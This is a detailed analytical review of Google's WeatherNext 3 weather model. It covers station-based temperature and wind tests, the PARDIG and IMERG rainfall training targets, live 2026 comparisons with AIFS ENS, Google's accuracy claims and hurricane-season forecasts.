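Correcting ENS with an airport's own past readings would make the comparison unfair at the held-out airports, since WeatherNext 3 never saw those readings. But a correction can also be fitted to readings from other stations. Lakatos tested this on 48-hour ECMWF temperature and wind forecasts for Germany from 2007 to 2016, hiding 30% of the stations from the methods. The corrected forecasts beat the raw ensemble in most settings, though no single method was best in all of them. WeatherNext 3's 40% gain over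 raw ENS is therefore probably larger than its gain over the corrected forecasts a careful ENS user already has.

A test by outsiders gives some idea of how the station head compares with a corrected forecast. Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, present a rival model that refines HRRR, the US weather agency's 3 km regional forecast, to 100 metres. They scored it against WeatherNext 3 and against HRRR corrected with EMOS for each station and time of day. The test covered stations in and around the United States from January to September 2026, with forecasts 3 to 48 hours ahead. Lower CRPS is better:

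| | Temperature (°C) | Dewpoint (°C) | Wind speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| HRRR corrected with EMOS | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| Vernier | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.46 |

WeatherNext 3 beat the corrected regional forecast by 14% on temperature and 30% on dewpoint, a strong result for a global model. It learns both variables from stations. Its error on wind, which it doesn't learn from stations, was more than twice that of the corrected regional forecast.

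The contrast supports training on station readings, but HRRR is a single forecast, and a corrected ensemble such as ENS might be harder to beat. The EMOS correction also had each station's record from 2017 to 2025. WeatherNext 3 probably trained on many of the same stations, because both groups took readings from the same US archive, although Shah and colleagues don't say so. The overlap makes the comparison fairer, but it means the comparison doesn't test WeatherNext 3 in unfamiliar places.

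The wind result looks worse than it is. Two networks supplied 89% of the wind readings, and many of their instruments are sheltered or closer to the ground than the standard 10 metres. WeatherNext 3's wind forecasts were on average 0.59 m/s stronger than the readings, which sheltering could largely explain. An emergency planner who wants to know the wind over open ground might not want the forecast to match those instruments.

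But the ensemble also greatly understated the uncertainty in its wind forecasts. Shah and colleagues divided each ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average forecast, which should give about 1. WeatherNext 3 scored 0.89 for temperature and dewpoint but only 0.45 for wind, so its wind forecasts differed from each other less than half as much as they should have.

They also checked whether the forecasts captured temperature differences between stations less than 3 km apart. The correlation with the observed differences was 0.24 for WeatherNext 3, 0.25 for uncorrected HRRR and 0.69 for the Vernier ensemble. Google runs the station head on a grid of about 5.5 km, so two places 2 km apart get almost the same forecast. Rasp and colleagues found little benefit from running it at exact station locations, but airports tend to be on flat ground, where a grid cell's average height is close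 to the true height. The exact location probably matters more in steep terrain.

### Regions with few stations

In its announcement, Google calls the 5 km forecasts "particularly vital" for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, where high-resolution forecasts have been scarce. The station test provides little evidence of how well they work there, because most of the held-out stations are in areas that already have many stations. The published scores are also averages over all of the held-out airports, so poor forecasts across central Africa could have little effect on them.

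Rasp and colleagues say the station head generalises well because it does only a few percent better at its training stations than at the held-out ones. This small gap is good evidence that it hasn't memorised individual stations, but not that it works in an unfamiliar climate or landscape.

Shah and colleagues tested that in their own model by holding out a whole region. When they held out only scattered 50 km squares, the model's average temperature error was about 26% lower than HRRR's. When they retrained it without any stations from the Great Plains, the advantage there fell to 12–13%. In the deserts of the western United States it was about 22%. The dewpoint advantage did not shrink in the same way, mostly because HRRR's air is too dry everywhere, so the correction for that carries over to regions that were held out.

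Vernier is a different model, so these figures don't transfer directly to WeatherNext 3. They suggest, however, that scattered test stations can make local temperature forecasts look better than they would be in a region with no stations. Google could shed some light on this without any retraining by publishing its existing scores for each continent. Training a station head without South American stations, for example, would be a stronger test and would take fairly little compute, because the core of the network stays frozen.

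### Tropical cyclones

For cyclones, Rasp and colleagues compared the average of each ensemble with the international archive of storm tracks, using storms from every ocean basin. WeatherNext 3's errors in position and strongest wind were slightly but consistently smaller than WeatherNext 2's. The gain was larger for storm size between one and three days ahead, measured by how far winds of 34 knots (63 km/h) extend from the centre.

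WeatherNext 2 was a strong baseline. It is nearly the same as the cyclone model that, according to Rasp and colleagues, led AI cyclone forecasting in the 2025 season. It was also trained on cyclone records, so those records can't explain WeatherNext 3's improvement over it. The possible explanations are the same as for the upper-air gains, including the larger network and the satellite images.

Because forecasts arrive late, Rasp and colleagues used the forecast from six hours earlier for each time and shifted it to match the latest report on the storm. This is roughly what a forecaster would have had. They counted only real storms that both models predicted, so the scores leave out false alarms and any storm that either model missed.

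The ensemble was too narrow for both wind strength and storm size, and generally more so than WeatherNext 2's. It therefore understates the chance that a storm turns out much stronger or larger than the average forecast, which may matter more for a hurricane warning than the average itself. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network has overfitted the cyclone data. This fits the training, in which storms are rare and the main cyclone targets carry 20 times the weight of upper-air temperature. For position, the spread was slightly worse than WeatherNext 2's at early lead times and slightly better later.

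### Artifacts in individual forecasts

Individual ensemble members contain patterns that look wrong on a map or over several hours. Rasp and colleagues describe three.

The hexagonal patterns that follow the network's mesh are most severe in the rain and station forecasts. For rain, the ensemble average still shows some of these patterns, but the median shows fewer.

The station temperatures also jump every six hours. Each forecast step uses new random numbers, so a member can change abruptly between hours 12 and 13. The rain forecasts also jump to some degree, but the hourly analysis fields have no noticeable jumps.

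A single member of the station forecast tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble average over the whole globe, and this bias changes from one six-hour step to the next. Google left the bias uncorrected because the fix it used for rain and cloud made the hexagonal patterns worse.

All three have the same cause. The training score treats each place and hour separately, so the network can produce the right range of temperatures in Madrid by making one ensemble member warm everywhere and another cold everywhere. The members then misrepresent how temperatures in Madrid relate to those in Warsaw.

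Whether these artifacts matter depends on how the forecast is used. They do little harm to an estimate of the chance of frost in one town at 6 am, because medians and probabilities at single points are largely free of them outside Antarctica. A power company that adds up heating demand across Europe could get a misleading range, because errors that should partly cancel between countries all have the same sign. A fruit grower who needs to know how long the temperature will stay below zero could also be misled, since one member may cross zero at hour 13 only because the network drew new random numbers. Google's announcement describes WeatherNext 3 as "maintaining physical consistency" from global winds down to local terrain, which overstates the consistency of individual members of the station forecast.

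## Precipitation: satellite-based targets and forecast skill

WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict three versions of rainfall at once: the rain that ECMWF's physics model simulates, NASA's IMERG estimate, and Google's PARDIG estimate. All three forecasts come from the same network, so comparing them gives the best available evidence on whether an observation-based target improves a forecast.

### Rain in analysis data

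Clouds can be less than 100 metres across, according to Google Research's *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, while the grid cells of global weather models are kilometres wide. A physics model with cells this large can't simulate individual showers, so it uses simplified formulas to estimate their combined rainfall in each cell. These formulas tend to produce drizzle too often, heavy rain too rarely, and afternoon storms too early in the day.

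Shalev and colleagues compared hourly rainfall around the world from 2016 to 2023 in several datasets:

| Dataset | Share of the globe with rain (at least 0.1 mm/h) | Rate exceeded in 1 of 100,000 cases (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| HRES, first hours of each forecast | 16.9% | 34.8 |
| IMERG Final | 10.2% | 34.0 |
| PARDIG | 7.4% | 58.9 |

The global averages differ much less, from 0.108 mm/h for PARDIG to 0.124 mm/h for HRES. ERA5 has only slightly more rain than PARDIG, but it falls over more than twice the area. The true rainy share is probably higher than PARDIG's, because PARDIG is trained on radar data that misses some drizzle.

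An AI model that learns rain from ERA5 or HRES also learns this excess drizzle.

*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google model that combines physics with neural networks and was trained directly on satellite-based rainfall. The model simulated rain better than ERA5 did, but its grid spacing was 2.8°, or about 300 km.

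### How NASA builds IMERG

Geostationary satellite images show cloud tops, so analysts can only guess at the rain below. Microwave sensors on satellites in lower orbits give more direct estimates, but each satellite passes over a given place only occasionally, so NASA combines data from many of them.

NASA first converts each sensor's readings into rain rates. It then adjusts the rates to agree with CORRA, a product derived from the radar and microwave imager on the GPM Core Observatory satellite. Finally, it merges the adjusted rates into half-hourly maps on a 0.1° grid.

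These maps still have gaps where no microwave sensor has passed recently. IMERG fills them by moving rain from the nearest overpass to where it should be at the time being mapped, a step called morphing. It also uses infrared images. Brempong, Hassen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Oya* that morphing can make the estimates much less accurate.

Morphing makes rain in IMERG change too slowly. Over the United States, the correlation between rain maps one hour apart is 0.51 for IMERG, 0.38 for PARDIG and 0.33 for ground radar. Part of the difference arises because IMERG averages over half an hour, while the other two are snapshots. Still, a network trained on IMERG may learn that showers last longer than they do.

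NASA releases an Early version after about 4 hours, a Late version after 14 hours and a Final version after three and a half months. The Final version, which WeatherNext 3 trained on, includes a monthly correction from rain gauges.

### How PARDIG fills in the radar's gaps

The radar on the GPM Core Observatory sends out pulses and measures the echoes from raindrops. Brempong and colleagues describe CORRA as the most accurate high-resolution rain estimate available from space. But the radar scans a strip only about 245 km wide, reaches no further than about 67° north and south, and returns to a given place every few days.

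PARDIG, short for "Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM", is Google's estimate of what this radar would measure if it covered everywhere, all the time. The live version takes four hourly frames of HRES fields and eight half-hourly satellite images as input. Its network is similar to WeatherNext 3's but smaller, with 16 transformer layers instead of 32. Like WeatherNext 3's station head, its output head can make a prediction for any point on the map. Training uses only the points that the radar measured, about 500,000 in each two-hour window. Google then runs the trained network on the whole 0.1° grid to get a map for every 15 minutes.

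A second version covers 1999 to 2023. It uses coarser satellite images and ERA5 instead of HRES, and it adds microwave soundings, which the live version doesn't have. WeatherNext 3 trained on a slightly earlier internal version of PARDIG. Rasp and colleagues list microwave soundings among its inputs.

The network doesn't predict a rain rate directly. It gives a probability for each of 14 ranges, from dry to more than 75 mm/h. To turn these into one number, Shalev and colleagues calculate the probability $E_k$ that the rate is at least $b_k$, for each boundary $b_k$ between ranges. They find the highest boundary where $E_k$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau_k$. If $E_k$ exceeds its threshold by $s$, and the probability for the next boundary falls short of its own threshold by $d$, the estimated rate $r$ is

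$$r=b_k+\frac{s}{s+d}\,(b_{k+1}-b_k).$$

Suppose the network gives a 36% chance of at least 4 mm/h and a 20% chance of at least 7 mm/h. The thresholds are 34% and 30%, so $s$ is 0.02 and $d$ is 0.10. The estimate is 4 + (0.02/0.12) × 3 = 4.5 mm/h.

The usual alternative is the median, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% everywhere. In this example the median would be below 4 mm/h. Using it across the globe would give too little rain, because the chance of heavy rain at any one point rarely reaches 50%. Shalev and colleagues chose lower thresholds so that rain rates occur about as often in PARDIG as in the radar data.

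PARDIG avoids the physics model's rain formulas, but it still depends on the analysis. HRES humidity, wind and temperature affect the estimate, and the long-record version even takes ERA5's rainfall as an input. Training on radar can correct recurring errors, such as excess drizzle, but it can't do much when the analysis puts a band of moist air in the wrong place and the clouds look ambiguous.

The timing of tropical rain may show this influence. In South America, Central Africa and South Asia, PARDIG's daily peak comes about an hour after ERA5's and one to two hours before IMERG's. No dense radar network covers these regions, so it isn't clear which timing is right. A version of PARDIG without analysis fields would show how much those fields matter, but Shalev and colleagues don't report one.

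Adding IMERG as an input made PARDIG perform worse against independent data. IMERG is most accurate when the GPM Core Observatory is overhead, because that satellite's microwave imager contributes to it. PARDIG trains only on those moments, so the network learned to give IMERG too much weight.

### How accurate PARDIG is

According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Satellite-Based Estimation and Detection of Rain* (2025), rain gauges are direct and very accurate but measure only single points, ground radar maps limited areas in detail, and only satellites cover nearly the whole globe. Shalev and colleagues therefore tested PARDIG against data it does not use, from radar networks in the United States, Europe and Japan and from 36,678 rain gauges.

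The US radar dataset, MRMS (Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor), merges data from about 180 radars into hourly maps at about 1 km resolution and adjusts the maps to match rain gauges. It is also the main independent reference for WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts.

The score in these tests is the critical success index, or CSI. It divides the number of hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no hits. These are the scores against MRMS for 2016 to 2023:

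| Dataset | 1 mm/h | 4 mm/h | 15 mm/h | 25 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| MSWEP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| IMERG Final | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| HRES | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MSWEP blends satellite data, ERA5 and rain gauges. PARDIG also had the best hourly scores in Europe and Japan, although every dataset did worse in Europe.

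PARDIG was trained on satellite radar passes from 2016 to 2023, the same years as the test. The overlap probably had little effect on the results, because the satellite radar covered only a few percent of the hours and places in the ground data. In 2024 and 2025, which were outside the training period, PARDIG's CSI at 1 mm/h in the United States was 0.49 and 0.48, about the same as in the earlier years.

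PARDIG beat IMERG Final at 89.9% of rain gauges, even though IMERG Final includes a gauge correction and PARDIG doesn't. Between 30°N and 30°S, PARDIG did better at 96.8% of gauges, but only 2,841 of the 36,678 gauges are there. IMERG Final did better mainly at some mountain sites, including parts of the Rockies and the Alps.

PARDIG's largest improvements over the other datasets come at extreme rain rates, as Shalev and colleagues say, but it still misses most extreme rain. For every 100 cases where MRMS shows at least 25 mm in an hour, PARDIG detects about 20 and produces about 63 false alarms. At 50 mm/h, its CSI is 0.03.

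Results for individual storms are mixed too. During the July 2025 flash floods in Kerr County, Texas, PARDIG scored 0.29 at 15 mm/h and IMERG Final scored 0.08. But MSWEP outperformed PARDIG in the heaviest rain of Hurricane Harvey in 2017, scoring 0.19 to PARDIG's 0.14 at 25 mm/h.

PARDIG is weakest in cold weather, probably because the satellite's radar often misses light snow. PARDIG underestimates winter precipitation in the Alps relative to summer, and it shows less precipitation than the other datasets beyond about 50° latitude. Forecasts trained on PARDIG may have the same fault, and tests in the United States would mostly not reveal it.

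The long-record version also has 13% less rain between 60°N and 60°S in 2001 to 2005 than in 2016 to 2023, probably because fewer satellites were available in the earlier period. WeatherNext 3 uses an internal version of PARDIG, with data from 1999 onward. If that version has the same flaw, the effect is probably small, because the final stages of training use only data from 2016 onward.

Google's November release includes both versions under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use the data with credit. The live archive starts in 2016. On 7 November 2026, new maps appeared an average of 4.9 hours after the time they showed. Other groups can now train two otherwise identical forecast models, one on ERA5 rain and one on PARDIG, and compare their forecasts.

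### Three rain forecasts from one network

Google's own test comes close to that experiment. Shalev and colleagues checked all three of WeatherNext 3's six-hour rainfall forecasts against MRMS. The forecasts share a core, inputs and starting time.

At a lead time of six hours, the PARDIG head's CRPS was about 15% lower than the IMERG head's and 30% lower than the analysis head's. These figures imply that the IMERG head's CRPS was about 18% lower than the analysis head's. Shalev and colleagues say the PARDIG head's advantage holds for other rain intensities and accumulation periods, but they give figures only for this case.

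The three forecasts share the same network size, grid and satellite input, so the gap between them is good evidence that the choice of target matters.

The test isn't perfectly controlled, though. PARDIG's much larger weight in training pushed the shared core to retain information useful for predicting it. The heads also trained together, so each may have benefited from the others' targets. Separate models with equal weights might show a smaller or larger gap. The published figures also cover only the United States.

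PARDIG is a better target than IMERG, even though it uses ECMWF's analysis fields and IMERG is closer to pure measurement. The target's accuracy seems to be what matters, whether or not analysis data helped to produce it.

### Scores for 2024

Rasp and colleagues compared the PARDIG head with WeatherNext 2 and ENS over the whole of 2024. WeatherNext 3 had lower errors, but by very different amounts depending on the reference:

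| Reference | Coverage | Rain total | Largest reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG Final | Global | 6 hours | 60% |
| MRMS | United States | 6 hours | 30% |
| Rain gauges | Uneven, mostly on land | 24 hours | 10% |

All three figures are for early lead times, where the gain is largest.

The 60% is high partly because IMERG is one of the model's training targets. The PARDIG head did not train on IMERG, but it shares a core with the head that did. NASA also calibrates IMERG to CORRA, the product that PARDIG learns from. WeatherNext 2 learned to predict precipitation from ECMWF's system, which includes ENS.

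Much of the gap may come from drizzle. HRES has rain over 17% of the globe at any time and IMERG over 10%, so HRES must have rain where IMERG has none over at least 7% of the globe. In those places, the CRPS is 0.3 mm if every ensemble member forecasts 0.3 mm and zero if they all forecast no rain. Removing the drizzle lowers the error a lot, but some of the drizzle may be real rain that IMERG missed.

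IMERG includes the tropics and oceans, where physics models have more trouble predicting rain, whereas MRMS covers only the contiguous United States. Rasp and colleagues also left out areas with poor radar data.

Gauges make any improvement look smaller, because a gauge measures one spot while the forecast describes a cell about 11 km wide. In a thunderstorm, one side of the cell may get 20 mm and the other side nothing, so even a perfect forecast for the cell would be wrong at the gauge. As a rough illustration, if 2 mm of a 3 mm error came from this mismatch, cutting the other 1 mm by 30% would lower the total error by only 10%. The longer accumulation period probably matters too, since a shower that arrives three hours late can make a six-hour forecast wrong without changing the daily total.

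The 30% figure against MRMS is the most useful of the three because MRMS was not a training target and its maps can be compared with a grid more fairly than gauges can. But the figure does not measure how well the model forecasts rain in Africa or over the Pacific.

It is also about the same as the PARDIG head's 30% advantage over WeatherNext 3's analysis head. If the two figures describe similar lead times, WeatherNext 3's analysis-based rain forecasts were hardly better than those of the older models, despite the larger network, finer grid and live satellite images. The new target would then account for most of the gain. This is a rough inference from rounded numbers, and the images may help the PARDIG head more than the analysis head.

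Rasp and colleagues found that the IMERG head scored better than the PARDIG head against IMERG, worse against MRMS, and about equally well against 24-hour gauge totals. The network and the weather were the same in each comparison, so a model's score depends partly on how closely its training target resembles the reference. The PARDIG head also has stronger honeycomb artifacts, which Rasp and colleagues attribute to its sharper forecasts.

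### Light rain and calibration

Rasp and colleagues used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of whether at least 0.2, 1 or 4 mm would fall in six hours. Both the PARDIG and IMERG heads beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at every threshold and lead time, against all three references. The improvement was largest near the boundary between rain and no rain.

This fits the drizzle explanation. It is useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella or paint a fence, but much less useful to someone managing a reservoir.

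A probability forecast should also be calibrated, which means that rain follows a 70% forecast about 70% of the time. For 1 mm of rain in six hours, WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated than WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were overconfident. Its calibration stayed stable throughout the 15-day forecast. ENS did especially badly six hours into the forecast, probably because a physics model has to run for some time before it produces realistic rain.

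The published calibration test uses only IMERG as the reference. Its threshold of 1 mm in six hours averages just 0.17 mm/h, so persistent drizzle can pass it. A model that learned from HRES will predict such rain more often than IMERG records it, and will look overconfident for that reason alone. A statistical correction might remove much of this error from WeatherNext 2 and ENS. Repeating the test with MRMS as the reference would show how much of WeatherNext 3's advantage remains.

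Rasp and colleagues also scored average and maximum rainfall over larger areas, again using IMERG as the reference. Compared with ENS, the PARDIG head showed no systematic loss of skill as the areas grew. This matters for rivers because a river's water level depends on rain over its whole basin.

### Google's "up to 50%"

Google DeepMind advertised a different figure for WeatherNext 3, claiming that its rain and snow forecasts are "up to 50 percent more accurate" and improved most where they used to be poor (Engadget, *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*, 2026). Gizmodo (2026) adds that the figure applies to forecasts a day or more ahead.

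Rasp and colleagues don't report a 50% figure in their text. It probably comes from the comparison with IMERG, where the gain starts at up to 60% and shrinks with lead time. The gain is at most about 30% against MRMS and 10% against gauges. If the 50% figure does come from IMERG, Google chose the comparison most favourable to its model. "Up to 30%" would have been a safer claim for the United States.

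The claim about less reliable regions is plausible, because PARDIG's advantage over IMERG is largest in the tropics. But that advantage is in estimating rain that has already fallen. Rasp and colleagues publish no regional scores for rain forecasts, so their paper doesn't establish that the forecasts improved most in those regions.

### Heavy rain

The highest threshold in the forecast tests is 4 mm in six hours, an average of 0.67 mm/h. Brempong and colleagues classify rain as heavy from 2.4 mm/h and extreme from 7 mm/h. Four millimetres can fall in a short burst or over an ordinary wet afternoon, so the test shows very little about floods. The CRPS includes heavier rain, but such rain is rare and has a limited effect on the average.

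PARDIG's results don't show how well WeatherNext 3 forecasts rain, because PARDIG estimates rain from images of the clouds at that time, while a forecast for tomorrow has to predict where the clouds will be. Training on PARDIG gives WeatherNext 3 realistic examples of heavy rain, which HRES mostly lacks, so it may well forecast heavy rain better than WeatherNext 2, but nobody has yet shown this with the 2024 forecasts.

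Rasp and colleagues stopped at 4 mm because heavier rain is too rare to score reliably, and they left extreme rain for future work. If an event happens on 1 occasion in 200, a forecast that always gives it a 0% chance has a Brier score of 0.005, which looks excellent. When events are this rare, small differences between models are hard to tell from chance, especially at long lead times.

But Shalev and colleagues got fairly stable scores from a full year of radar data, even at 15 mm/h. PARDIG's CSI at that rate in the United States was about 0.24 to 0.25 in each year from 2023 to 2025. Forecasts are harder to score than estimates, but a year of MRMS data should be enough to test WeatherNext 3 at 10 or 20 mm in six hours, at least for the first day or two of a forecast.

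## Live tests since July 2026

The version of WeatherNext 3 that Google runs for its users was trained on two and a half more years of weather than the version in the 2024 tests, and it starts from a newer ECMWF system. Its training data end on 30 June 2026, so the cleanest tests use weather from 1 July onward.

Tests on current weather also remove some of the benefits of hindsight, because developers can't tune a model on weather that hasn't happened yet and the model has to run on whatever data arrive in time. In *RealBench*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for relying mostly on delayed reanalyses such as ERA5. The criticism applies less to WeatherNext 3, because its 2024 test already started from operational HRES analyses. But an archive of satellite images may be more complete than the live feed was at the time.

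### Google's six-week comparison

Rasp and colleagues compared the live versions of WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, on forecasts starting at 00 and 12 UTC from 1 July to 11 August 2026. They used version 2 of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May with Cycle 50r1. The last 15-day forecast ended on 26 August, eight days before the paper came out on 3 September, which left little time for a longer test.

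| What they scored | Reference | Result for WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper air | Analysis | CRPS about 10% lower than AIFS ENS on average over the first week |
| Surface fields on the grid | Analysis | Better than AIFS ENS for most variables and lead times |
| Temperature and humidity | Held-out airports | Station head substantially better than AIFS ENS |
| Wind | Held-out airports | CRPS 5% lower than the other models |
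| Six-hour rain | MRMS, the US radar-based estimate | PARDIG head best |
| Six-hour and daily rain | Rain gauges | PARDIG and IMERG heads about equal, both well ahead of AIFS ENS |

WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS on every upper-air variable. Its larger ensemble explains almost none of the 10% gap. The ordinary CRPS of a well-calibrated ensemble of $m$ members is too high by a fraction of about $1/m$, which is 1.6% for WeatherNext 3's 64 members and 2.0% for the 51 in AIFS ENS, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points.

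In the upper-air test, Rasp and colleagues scored each model against the analysis fields it had started from, so the two references differed slightly. Both sets of fields come from the same ECMWF data, but those for AIFS ENS pass through that model's own grid, which has a spacing of about 0.28°, before conversion to 0.25°. The extra step smooths out some detail, and smoother fields are easier to predict. This probably helps AIFS ENS a little, so the true gap may be slightly more than 10%.

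The surface test has the opposite problem, because Rasp and colleagues scored AIFS ENS against the 0.1° HRES analysis, which contains detail that a 0.25° forecast can't have. When they scored AIFS ENS against its own starting fields instead, its errors fell substantially. WeatherNext 3 was still ahead for most variables and lead times, but by less than in the main comparison.

WeatherNext 2 is a weaker baseline in this test than it was in 2024, because its live version never trained on output from Cycle 50r1, while WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS both trained on some. The paper gives the end of that version's training data as the end of 2024 in one place and the end of 2025 in another, but the earliest Cycle 50r1 output that Google used dates from January 2026. Part of WeatherNext 3's lead over WeatherNext 2 may therefore come from more recent training rather than a better design, and retraining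 WeatherNext 2 might remove that part of the lead.

The forecasts came from live systems, but the scores again don't account for how late each forecast reaches users. Rasp and colleagues also left out the runs that started between ECMWF's analyses, so the six weeks of live forecasts don't test hourly starts, the feature that depends most on fresh satellite images. The evidence for hourly starts still comes from the 2024 rain test.

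Six weeks is also a small sample. The test has 84 start times, but they are only 12 hours apart, so consecutive forecasts cover nearly the same weather. For forecasts a week ahead, the test has perhaps six independent cases. Rasp and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. The 10% gap is probably real, because it appears across all the upper-air variables, but a 2% difference in one variable could easily be chance.

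The season also limits what the tests can show. Most of the airports are in the northern hemisphere, where July and August have few of the long, cold nights that make valley temperatures hard to predict. Summer in the United States is also a poor time to test PARDIG's main known weakness, light snow.

### What the live station and rain scores add

At the held-out airports, AIFS ENS did about as well as WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly worse on wind. WeatherNext 3's station head did much better than both on temperature, so its 2024 advantage over older models also holds against a current rival AI model. As in 2024, though, Rasp and colleagues did not statistically correct the other models' forecasts.

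The live test makes ENS, the physics-based ensemble, look worse than it should because Rasp and colleagues used the free public copy of its forecasts. That copy has a 0.25° grid, while ECMWF runs ENS at about 0.1°. The coarser grid affects AIFS ENS much less because that model's own grid is close to 0.25°. ECMWF has also released a model that fills in hourly values for its AI forecasts, but the hourly output was not yet readily available for the comparison.

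The rain results are noisy, especially against MRMS. They are fairer than the 2024 results in that every reference was independent of the model's training targets, because IMERG Final, NASA's satellite estimate, was not available for these weeks. According to Google's developer guide, the advertised improvement of "up to 50%" comes from a comparison with IMERG, which the live test could not repeat.

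AIFS ENS also beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS on rain at the gauges. The 2024 rain scores used those two models as baselines, so the 30% improvement measured against MRMS would probably have been smaller with AIFS ENS as the baseline.

### Brightband's Operational WeatherBench

In its announcement, Google calls WeatherNext 3 "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date," citing independent live evaluations by Brightband, an AI weather company. Brightband runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a public ranking of AI and physics-based models, and scores the models' live forecasts every day with standard metrics and an open toolkit.

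A live ranking by another company is a useful check because Google can't choose the test period afterwards. But Google cites the result without giving any scores, dates or list of variables. A ranking of forecast skill can support the word "accurate" but hardly "most advanced". Google also made the claim on a short record. By 3 September, when it did so, Brightband could have scored at most about nine weeks of forecasts from after the model's training data ended.

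A model's ranking depends heavily on the reference used to score it. Scores against an analysis would test the upper-air and gridded surface forecasts, but they would provide almost no evidence of whether station readings and radar-based rainfall improved the model. Improvements from those observations could even lower the model's score, because a model that copied the analysis system's excess drizzle would score better than one that correctly forecast a dry day.

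Another daily ranking with this weakness is the *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026), which the developer VIDRAFT announced in November. It scores temperature, wind and rain forecasts for 24 cities against ERA5. It compares models only on cases for which all of them have forecasts, so a model can't improve its ranking by skipping difficult days. The nine entries include ECMWF's AI and physics models and VIDRAFT's own blend of several forecasts, but not WeatherNext 3. The PARDIG rain forecast would probably do worse on this leaderboard than it does against radar.

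Brightband is independent of Google but has some ties to it. According to NeuronFeed, a site that profiles AI companies, Brightband's founding team includes Ryan Keisler, Daniel Rothenberg, who has worked at Google Research, and Julian Green, who ran projects at Google X. All three names also appear in the acknowledgements of the WeatherNext 3 paper. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong. Brightband develops its own AI weather models, so it has a reason not to flatter a competitor, and the scoring toolkit is open for anyone to inspect.

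Other groups can run their own tests with Google's archive of WeatherNext 3 forecasts, which begins on 1 January 2026 and is available on request. The first six months may not be a fair test, because the current operational model trained on data through June and would already have trained on the weather it was forecasting. Google also has a version trained only through 2025 and may have used it for those months, but it describes the model behind the archive only as "an operational version".

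The comparison with Vernier, the 100-metre US model, scored WeatherNext 3 from January to September 2026, so the same question applies. Any effect is probably small, because the core of the network trained only briefly on recent data and the station head overfits only slightly. Rescoring July to September alone would answer the question.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasters have published the most detailed outside assessments since the launch, but most of these refer only to "Google DeepMind's model", and Google has at least two. Google made its earlier cyclone model open source on 6 August, four weeks before it announced WeatherNext 3. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the earlier model with giving up to an extra day of warning.

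The season's main statistics probably describe Google's earlier model, not WeatherNext 3. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific storms through 6 September. Google's model had smaller track errors than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and it beat the center's official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. The comparison did not include ECMWF's models. The figures end three days after Google announced WeatherNext 3, which Lowry describes as the "newest, experimental" system.

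Hurricane Isaias is a better case because it came a month after the launch. It struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), Google's models predicted the time of landfall three days ahead to within a few hours, while the European and American physics-based ensembles were at least 24 hours too late and too far west.

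The company HurriLab scored the ensembles' tracks with the fair energy score. This is the fair CRPS with storm positions in place of temperatures:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

Here $x_i$ is the storm's position in member $i$, $y$ is its true position, and the double bars mean distance. If three members all put the storm at the same point 60 km too far west, the score is 60 km, but if they are each 60 km off and evenly spaced around the true position, it is about 8 km. A lower score is better, so an ensemble whose members agree closely does well only if they are also close to the true position.

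Google's models came first, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble, the American AI ensemble and then the two physics-based ensembles. All current versions of Google's model were nearly tied. If WeatherNext 3 was one of them, as seems likely, its satellite images and larger network made no visible difference to its track forecasts for this storm. That fits the 2024 results, in which its track forecasts were only slightly better than WeatherNext 2's. One hurricane is far too small a sample to detect so small a difference.

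Google's lead is much smaller for storm intensity. Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, said the model still needs some work (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Google's model had the most accurate track forecast for Isaias, but the center's blend of models did better on intensity. In Franklin's figures to early September, Google's model was about level with the official intensity forecast and behind a blend that corrects its member models for their recent biases.

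The intensity results still offer some support for training on observations. Google's cyclone models learn a storm's strongest wind from historical storm records. ECMWF's AI model learns mainly from analyses, whose grids are too coarse to represent the strongest winds near a storm's centre. In 2025 its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple average of past storms, according to Lowry. In August 2026 ECMWF began correcting the forecasts after they are run, which cut the error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. So the bias from the analyses is large, but it can be reduced without training the forecast model on storm records. ECMWF has so far applied the correction only to its single AI forecast, not to the ensemble.

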